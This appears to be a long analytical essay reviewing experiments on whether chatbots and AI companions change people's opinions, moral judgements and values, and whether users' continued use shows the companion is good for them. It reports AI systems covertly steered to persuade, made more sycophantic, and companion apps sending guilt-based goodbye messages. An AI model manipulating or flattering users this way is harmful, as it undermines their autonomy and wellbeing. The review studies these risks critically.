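Talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes can change what people think about a political issue, and a little of the change remains months later. The evidence that it can change their values is much weaker. Chatbots have shifted people's moral judgements of particular events, but it is unclear how much of that shift lasts. In the experiment that measured values most directly, people's values changed, but the change had nearly disappeared one task later.

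These results also come from situations quite unlike having a companion. Researchers assigned people to a chatbot they had never talked to, usually chose the subject, and paid them to talk for a few minutes. Someone who has confided in the same companion for three years might be more open to its influence, or might have learned when to ignore it.

### Changing people's minds about policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a language model that researchers had told which side to argue for, then rated the statement again. For comparison, some people only read a 200-word message written by a model. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its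 message, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Each difference was 3 to 4 points on the scale.

Being able to reply therefore seems to help a persuader on balance, even though it also lets the other person object. But a conversation also contains far more information than a short message, and models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some AI systems to about the length and speed of a human debater's messages. The AI's effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, which was level with that of elite debaters the researchers had coached. A companion that sends short, chatty messages would probably lose some of its advantage too.

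Personalisation made little difference in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The result suggests that a few personal facts are not enough to make a model much more persuasive. A companion may know much more about its user, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from years of stored conversations. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

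Models released later in 2025 were persuasive too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising. A conversation with a chatbot added 20 percentage points to the share of Americans who would let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a campaign video of up to a minute added about 14. In a second experiment, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 argued against whatever view each participant already held, and the share who took the chatbot's side was 12 to 19 percentage points higher than in a comparison group. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

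Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking with an AI about the petition made people 13 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 20 points in another. However, the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

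A companion that mirrors its user by always agreeing with them may not change their mind about anything, but it could still get them to act on a view they had never acted on before. Their behaviour would then change without any change in their attitudes, let alone their values.

The policy results do not show a change in values either. Someone who turns against a higher minimum wage because a chatbot told them it destroys jobs may care about badly paid workers as much as before.

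### What is left after a month, and after ten

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their experiments with debaters in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when 2,782 of the participants rated the same political statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

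The remaining effect is still notable because the conversation typically took only fourteen minutes. Its persistence also makes it less likely that people had simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. To measure an effect on behaviour, the researchers had also given people a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

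The fading partly supports the exit argument, because a chatbot's influence on someone's opinions should mostly fade after they stop using it, even if they never noticed it. But this doesn't protect people who keep using a companion, since they may hear the same view again the next evening, before the effect of the first conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI, but their follow-up could not test the effect of hundreds of conversations with the same system.

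### A chatbot that discussed right and wrong

Moral judgements are closer to values than opinions about tuition fees are. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant read eight descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

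After rating each of four events, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot. After rating each of the other four, they talked with a different chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each event again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight again about two weeks later.

The researchers instructed the first chatbot to push against the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot emphasised factors such as harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. The researchers also told the chatbot not to say which way it was pushing.

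| Events | Average rating at the start | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Conversation about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes lasted and even grew stronger. But the movement after the conversation was not statistically significant in either direction, and the claim that the changes lasted has a more serious problem.

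People's ratings vary somewhat from day to day for no important reason. Someone who would usually give the manager a 6 might give him an 8 on a day when their own boss has annoyed them. Two weeks later, they will probably give a rating closer to 6. This is called regression to the mean. It makes unusually high ratings fall and unusually low ones rise, which are the same directions the chatbot was pushing.

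The control events in the table cannot reveal this drift. Their starting ratings were a mix of high and low, so they averaged near the middle of the scale. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes would largely cancel out.

The same problem affects the researchers' overall measure of persuasion. Suppose that, by chance alone, a person's rating of one event falls from 8 to 7 and their rating of another rises from 3 to 4. If the person had discussed these events with the persuasive chatbot, both changes would count as successful persuasion, giving an average score of 0.23. If they were control events, the fall would count as negative and the rise as positive, giving an average of only 0.10. The measure would therefore show persuasion even though none had occurred.

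Teng and colleagues try to rule out this explanation in their supplement by separating control events first rated above 5 from those first rated below it. This works fairly well for the immediate effect. Neither set of control ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, but ratings of events discussed with the persuasive chatbot did. People in the control conversations may have remembered and repeated their first rating, while discussing an event for five minutes may have made people reconsider it. A neutral conversation about the same event would have been a better comparison. Still, the chatbot probably changed some judgements in the short term.

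The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. By the two-week follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control events had also fallen significantly, although no chatbot had argued for leniency. Ratings of the low-rated control events had risen, but not by a statistically significant amount. Teng and colleagues note that the high control ratings fell after the first session, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed down. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

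But this means the gap between the two had narrowed, possibly to nothing. The chatbot may only have sped up a change in ratings that would have happened anyway. Testing this would require comparing the whole change from the start to the follow-up with the same change in matched control events, which the researchers do not report. If the high control ratings had fallen by 0.6 over the two weeks, for example, the chatbot's lasting effect would be less than 0.1, not the 0.67 that the table seems to show.

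Ratings rose by about 1.5 points when the chatbot argued for a stricter view. This rise is harder to explain away, but it comes from only 26 people. Average ratings in this experiment started between about 5.5 and 6, so the low ones also had further to drift upward.

Even a lasting effect might not be a change in values. The chatbot could make the same person stricter about one event and more lenient about another, so the experiment was not designed to shift any general value in one direction. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently than their judgements of how immoral the behaviour was. The follow-up also used the same eight events, so it could not show whether people would have judged a new event differently.

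### A shift in value priorities that faded within minutes

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came much closer to measuring values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. One person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where he and his partner wanted to live. Another had signed a lease two hours from home, where his family relied on him to look after a younger sibling with a learning disability. After each dilemma, participants answered a new set of 19 questions from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's model, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

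All participants dealt with the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before giving advice on the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think the problem through, without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

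The main outcome was how much weight people gave to their own interests compared with their relations to others. Rahman and colleagues calculated it from four groups of values, after subtracting each person's average rating:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × achievement and power) / 7 − (security, conformity and tradition + care for others) / 2

Each name stands for the person's average score on that group of values, and the numbers 4 and 3 reflect how many questions measured the first two groups. An overall score of zero means the person gives equal weight to personal and social values.

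All four groups started slightly on the social side. Compared with people who had only read the fixed text, those who talked with ChatGPT then moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations), those who used Claude by 0.38 points (0.46) and those who used Gemini by 0.31 points (0.37). These shifts are about as large as the effects in earlier experiments that set out to change people's value priorities.

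After the third dilemma, the differences from the comparison group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The whole session typically took 29 minutes, so the effect had faded within minutes. About two thirds of the narrowing came from chatbot users moving back, and the rest from the comparison group, whose priorities kept drifting slowly towards personal focus without any conversation.

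Most of the original shift was a rise in achievement and power, with participants describing themselves as more ambitious. Care for others fell in the adjusted scores, but largely because the adjustment subtracts people's average rating across all the values, and that average had risen. The ratings for care itself had barely changed.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether people's values had become more alike. By the third dilemma, chatbot users differed less from one another than people in the comparison group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others. But there was no sign that they ranked the values in a more similar order. Part of the difference arose because people in the comparison group had become more varied, so the result should be treated with caution until it is repeated.

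The experiment can't show that the models' own values caused the temporary shift. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, and participants had to put their thoughts into words. Someone who spends four more minutes thinking about a job offer may think more about ambition, with or without a chatbot. Participants' advice contained more of the words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, but how much they borrowed did not explain how far their values moved.

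A temporary shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. Suppose the woman with the frail father accepts the job in another city during a conversation with her companion. Her priorities may be back to normal by the evening, but that won't help him much if she has already accepted. Several years in an ambitious workplace might then change her values in a way that the conversation did not.

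### Effects that last longer when teaching is the aim

This shift was short-lived, but other brief interventions may have a lasting effect on values. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise, without AI, that aimed to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later.

An AI-led lesson on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, also had an effect that lasted at least two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to this lesson or to an unrelated conversation of the same length. The chatbot explained the idea, asked people to apply it to different situations, and then had them give their own examples.

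Intellectual humility is a general and normally very stable disposition, though it is not one of Schwartz's ten values. In the comparison group, which had an unrelated conversation, scores before and after correlated at 0.90. The lesson raised humility by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale more than the unrelated conversation did, just under half a standard deviation, and the difference was the same two weeks later. About 15% of those who took the lesson improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 5% of the comparison group.

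Participants had just been taught why humility is good, so some may have learned to describe themselves as humble without becoming humbler. The experiment did not test whether they became more willing to admit a mistake. It also differs from Rahman and colleagues' experiment in too many ways to establish why one effect lasted and the other didn't. Practice and an explicit lesson are plausible reasons for the difference, but people who receive an explicit lesson also know what they are being taught. When a companion's everyday advice leans toward certain values, users get no explicit lesson and no warning that the advice might influence them.

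Commitments to democracy and tolerance, which are also close to values, did not change in any simple way. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on a political issue. Most argued with an AI, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Those who passed the researchers' quality checks could repeat the task on a different issue two weeks later.

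Arguing with the AI did not clearly make people more tolerant than writing the essay did. People who defended their own view against the AI ended the first session with less support for democratic norms than people who defended theirs in an essay, though the essay group was small. People who argued against their own view with the AI became slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives in the two weeks between sessions, by 0.17 standard deviations. However, Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and there was no significant change over the study as a whole. These results are a poor basis for predicting how a companion would change someone's political values.

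### Do people notice that an AI is influencing them?

An experiment on writing assistants suggests that people often can't recognise an unwelcome influence, although the exit argument assumes that they can. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write about social issues while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The subjects included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

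In two experiments with 2,582 participants, those with a biased AI writing assistant moved towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants generally did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own opinions had changed, Scientific American reports. Telling them about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, did not reduce the effect, so recognising an influence may not be enough to escape it. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for warnings.

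An autocomplete tool differs from a companion because it puts words into text that people are writing in their own voice. People may be less likely to mistake a companion's opinions for their own. But autocomplete is still a useful example of influence without open argument, and a slant in a model's everyday advice would be another.

People can fail to notice inaccurate claims even when an AI argues openly. In the experiments with debaters, participants said whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. Most people can't check dozens of facts during a conversation, and someone who trusts a companion may have even less reason to try.

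The two experiments on moral judgements and value priorities provide less direct evidence about awareness. Teng and colleagues say that their participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence, but they inferred this from people finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Someone can notice that a friend is trying to change their mind and still like that friend just as much. Asking participants directly would have been better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) did this by asking people to describe in their own words what they thought a chatbot had been trying to achieve, before revealing that it had a hidden incentive.

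Rahman and colleagues asked people to rate their chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's value priorities shifted, which was not statistically significant. With 150 chatbot users, the experiment could have missed a modest link. Even so, users probably can't judge how much a conversation has influenced them by how much they liked it.

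People may also underestimate an influence they can see. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites this research as evidence that participants often underestimate an AI's effect on them.

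In their own experiment, Wise and colleagues found that people were more likely to resist framing that went against their political leanings. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. The chatbots had the same facts, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of the framing. However, about a third of the conservatives who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of the liberals who talked with the one favouring increases, held their original position more strongly afterwards.

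The experiment covered only one issue, and 178 of the 514 people who started did not finish or did not meet its requirements. Some of those who hardened their position might have done so after any discussion of the subject. Still, it makes sense that people push back when a chatbot appeals to values they reject. Liberals were more easily swayed by the chatbot that favoured cuts, which appealed to values they already held. Someone who has chosen a companion that suits them is more likely to hear appeals to values they already hold, so they may have less reason to notice its influence or to leave because of it.

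## Do people keep choosing a companion because it does them good?

Someone who talks to the same AI companion most evenings for a year has chosen it hundreds of times. It seems natural to infer that the companion is good for them, since otherwise they would have stopped. The exit argument relies on a similar inference, that people who stay with a companion accept what it is doing to them.

The best experiment so far weakens the inference that people keep choosing a companion because it does them good. Over four weeks, an AI that acted like a friend became much less appealing to people, yet they became sadder to part with it. They ended up no healthier than people who used a more distant AI. But there is little evidence that most users are addicted, and many stop using their companions.

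### Wanting, liking and benefit

Suppose a widower chats with an AI companion every night. He may feel a strong urge to open the app, he may enjoy the conversation, and the chats may improve his life, but any of these could be true without the others. His decision to open the app is direct evidence only of the urge.

Psychologists call the urge "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking". The two normally rise and fall together, according to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, and addiction is the best-known exception. An addict can crave a drug long after it stops giving pleasure, even while knowing it does harm.

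Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes people want a drug more without making them like it more. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge explain that the theory requires only a growing gap between wanting and liking. They are replying to some critics who thought liking had to fall, and they add that there is little evidence that it usually does in addiction. The widower could therefore enjoy his companion as much as ever and still use it more than his enjoyment would explain.

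*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that people normally want things because they find them rewarding. The review notes that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with the brain's dopamine systems, as with cocaine. A chatbot does not act on the brain chemically in this way, so researchers need to show that it can separate wanting from liking, rather than assume so because it is popular.

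### An AI with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation by varying how hard an AI tried to build a bond. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. The model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before producing each word.

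The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for example because it expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences or took an interest in the user. The other was formal and impersonal. They then trained a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to make relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one of the layers:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

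In the main trial, the researchers set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The AI was most distant at −1 and most relationship-seeking at 1, while 0 left the model unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more sociable as λ increased, and its replies remained coherent.

The model was steered to be friendly rather than instructed to be, because users can often talk a model out of such an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

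But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the main trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. The relationship-seeking AI was therefore probably both warmer and more likely to agree with people, and the trial cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also assigned half to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. They gave half of all participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations through summaries, much as commercial companions do.

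In a separate study, another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. Comparing the two studies helps to show which effects needed repeated contact, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

The participants were ordinary adults, and only 4% had been using AI daily for companionship or support. They earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started the conversations reached the end. Because they were paid, the trial cannot show how many would have kept talking to the AI by choice, only what they thought of it and whether they expected to want more.

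### Less appealing, but harder to part with

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking AI (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). Ratings are out of 100, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4* |
| How likeable it was | 5.4* |
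| How helpful it was | 0.2 |
| Feeling that it understood them | 10.3* |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0* |
| Relying on it between conversations | 2.7* |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8* |

These figures don't show how ratings changed over time. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-seeking AI less engaging, and half from people finding the relationship-avoiding one more engaging.

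People found the AI most appealing and became most attached to it at a moderate warmth setting of about 0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28.

Memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, although they did notice it. They rated how well the AI seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the distant ones, so warmth alone may give people much of the feeling of being known. A month of short chats also gives an AI much less to remember than several years of use would, so this result is weak evidence about long-term companions.

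Over the weeks, the AI's appeal fell and people felt less understood, but their sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that wanting the AI had become separate from liking it. After a month, people who had talked with relationship-seeking AI were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which was not the case after a single session.

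The evidence for a separation is weaker than it first appears. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when the question was effectively a different one. At the end of the first week, participants were saying goodbye until Monday, but at the end of the fourth they were losing the AI for good. They might have been just as sad if the study had ended after a week. Sadness at losing something is also an imperfect measure of wanting it, since people are also sad to lose things they simply enjoy.

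The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting with it had risen or fallen. About 23% liked the AI less but were sadder to part with it, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so about 28% would have shown this combination if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and sadness tended to move together. Sadness rose for about 56% of the people whose liking fell and about 77% of those whose liking rose.

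Still, random assignment to relationship-seeking AI produced the combination in about one extra person in 23. Discussing emotional topics with such an AI, which is closer to how people use companions, produced it in one extra person in 11 compared with debating policy with a distant AI. The classification counted even tiny changes, so these people were not necessarily seriously dependent, but the trial does suggest that an AI's friendliness can increase people's attachment without a matching increase in enjoyment.

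At the end, participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had only one session. But overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version too.

### Health and loneliness

Liking and wanting would matter less if the AI had clearly improved people's lives. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks, and combined them into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on either score. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average benefit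 or harm.

Immediately after a conversation, people felt better with relationship-seeking AI than with the distant AI, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated UK policy. Surprisingly, the policy debaters had improved compared with the single-session group, while those who discussed emotional topics had stayed the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time from something more useful. The comparison with the single-session group wasn't randomised, so this is best treated as a hypothesis.

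These results come from comparing a warm AI with a cold one. If just having something to talk to every day helps people, both groups would have benefited and the difference between them would be zero. Most participants also weren't looking for a companion, and lonely people may have more to gain.

Other studies do find that companions reduce loneliness in the short term. Silicon Canals describes five from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, including experiments and a week-long study. People seemed to become less lonely partly because they felt heard. Some AI systems also help people practise for human company. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, adults with autism who rehearsed conversations with a specialised chatbot called Noora developed empathy skills that carried over to real conversations.

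A chat can make someone feel less lonely at the time but lonelier over the following months, if chatting replaces time with other people. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would stop for $40 a week. On average, participants became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks, yet until then they had kept choosing to use ChatGPT. They may have been right to, since it presumably helped them with other things. The trial left out anyone who would have refused the $40, perhaps including the people most attached to AI.

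MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that the lab and OpenAI also ran a trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, describes the results as mixed, with some people getting short-term relief, while heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and emotional reliance. Participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonelier people may simply have used it more.

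The longest study has the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But initial engagement did not directly predict later well-being, and the indirect links through continued use were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers measured continued engagement, time with others and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends.

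Companions probably relieve loneliness for an evening. It is unknown whether they reduce it over a year, and the two-week trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. People who judge a companion by how they feel after using it could easily overestimate its long-term benefit.

### Habit, self-control and addiction

People can also keep using something because they find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this for social media, before companions became common. They paid some people to cut back temporarily and offered some a tool to limit their own screen time. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests it had partly been a habit. People with the tool also cut their use substantially, though they didn't have to set a limit. The experiment took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, according to their policy brief, also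 called *Digital addiction*.

They used these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. Participants also seemed partly unaware of these problems. If the same were true of companions, people would themselves prefer to avoid a good deal of their continued use.

But companions may be less habit-forming than social media. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games daily for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In the MIT Media Lab's survey of 404 regular companion users, only 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour.

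Some users clearly struggle. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who felt hooked on role-play, companions or asking endless questions. Many of them had tried to quit and failed, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*.

The exit argument does not easily explain why these people stayed when they knew they had a problem. However, they were complaining that their use had taken over their lives, not that their values had changed. People also post on such boards because they are struggling, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is.

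Some surveys of chatbot dependence report implausibly high rates. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites one in which 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. A rate that high probably includes a lot of ordinary use. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found that many researchers borrow their criteria from other behavioural addictions, and that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis.

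Distress at losing a companion is also hard to interpret. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a close friend moves abroad, so distress doesn't by itself show addiction. Kirk and colleagues think that displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, describes their results better than addiction.

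### Coming to see the AI as a friend

Some of the largest effects in the four-week trial were on how people thought about AI. Those who had talked with a relationship-seeking AI placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. Their ratings of how conscious AI systems seem were also 11 points higher.

Relationship-seeking AI had a smaller effect on whether participants believed that AI is really conscious, has feelings and can experience pleasure or pain. It raised this belief by 5 points out of 100 after a month, but had no significant effect in the single-session study. Most people still didn't think AI was conscious. Memory, which had not made the AI more appealing, made people see it as slightly more of a friend and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious.

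These are changes in belief, but they could affect how people apply their values. Someone who cares about preventing suffering and comes to think chatbots can suffer might start to care how people treat them.

The trial could eventually provide more direct evidence about political influence. In the policy debates, the AI argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support before and after. The trial randomly assigned the AI's warmth, so these ratings could show how much a bond adds to an AI's persuasiveness. Kirk and colleagues left the results for a separate paper, and none of their published outcomes measures broad values.

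### Who leaves, and what makes it hard

About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey by Zhang and colleagues (108 of 439) had stopped using the service within roughly a year, which is good evidence that many people can leave. People who had used chatbots mainly for companionship, or had confided in them more, were no more likely to stay than others.

Heavy users, however, were more likely to stay. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start had roughly twice the odds of still using Character.AI. If companions do influence values, the people most likely to stay are presumably also the most exposed, because they talk to companions most. Among 331 continuing users, the number who described using their chatbot for company also rose, from 173 to 217.

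Leaving one companion for another may be easier than it seems. Hwang and colleagues had companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week, and by the third week the users saw it in much the same way as their own companion. This suggests that people who leave one company's product can quickly rebuild a similar relationship elsewhere, but the new companion may have similar values.

Giving up companions altogether can be harder. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that most human relationships change or end as people move, marry or die, but an AI companion can be available indefinitely. They describe Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it. One user had worried about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped. Beliefs about AI consciousness could therefore affect whether people leave, since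 deleting a companion is harder for someone who thinks it might suffer.

Companies can also encourage people to stay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages when a user said goodbye. The messages, which appealed to guilt or hinted that the user would miss out on something, significantly increased engagement. A user's choice to stay after such a message is very weak evidence that staying did them any good.

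Many users would deny that they don't understand their own choices. Sara Megan Kay, who has written for years about her AI husband, told Axios that most people who choose AI companionship "know exactly what we are getting into. We're lonely, not stupid." Kay is probably right that users understand the comfort and the limits of the relationship, since they experience both every day. It is much harder for anyone to tell from experience whether a companion has gradually changed what they care about.

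Even a companion that is clearly good for someone is a problem for the exit argument. Suppose the widower's companion has eased his loneliness, but its advice has also slowly led him to put his own comfort ahead of his family. He can't escape the influence without losing the company. He might notice the change, dislike it and still sensibly stay because he needs someone to talk to, so his staying wouldn't show whether he welcomed the change in his values.

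## Would companions push everyone the same way?

When companions mirror their users, people's values stay different and may move further apart, whereas a lean that companions share draws people's values together. Current models seem to do both, depending on the subject. They tend to mirror views that a user has made known. But when someone asks for advice without revealing what they care about, the model has little to mirror, and its own lean matters more. Companions are therefore most likely to push everyone the same way on questions where users haven't yet said, or decided, what they think.

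### A simple model

Suppose a user's score on some value is x and the model leans towards m. The companion expresses a mixture of the two:

c = λx + (1 − λ)m

Here λ is the degree of mirroring (it has nothing to do with the warmth setting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues). At 0 the companion ignores the user's values, and at 1 it only repeats them. Each week the user moves a small fraction, α, of the way towards what the companion expresses:

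weekly change in x = α(c − x) = α(1 − λ)(m − x)

If α is 0.01 and the companion does no mirroring (λ = 0), the user closes 1% of the remaining gap to the model's lean each week, which adds up to about 41% of the original gap in a year (1 − 0.99^52). If λ is 0.8, the user closes about 10% in a year, and if λ is 1, the user doesn't move. These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured α for a companion, and 1% a week could be far too high.

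The table applies the model to a population where half the people score 2 on tradition and half score 4, with a model lean of 3.5. It also includes companions that exaggerate, which express 4.2 to someone at 4, one point above the average.

| What the companion does | Lower half after a year | Upper half after a year | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses only the model's lean (λ = 0) | 2.61 | 3.80 | 3.20 | 1.19 |
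| Mostly mirrors the user (λ = 0.8) | 2.15 | 3.95 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Only mirrors the user (λ = 1) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Exaggerates the user's distance from the average by 20% | 1.89 | 4.11 | 3.00 | 2.22 |
| Exaggerates by 20%, with the same pull towards the lean as at λ = 0.8 | 2.05 | 4.05 | 3.05 | 2.00 |

Mirroring slows the effect of a lean but stops it only if the mirroring is complete. At λ = 0.8, users take about five years to move as far as they would in one year without mirroring. Exaggeration alone leaves the average where it was and increases the spread by about 11%.

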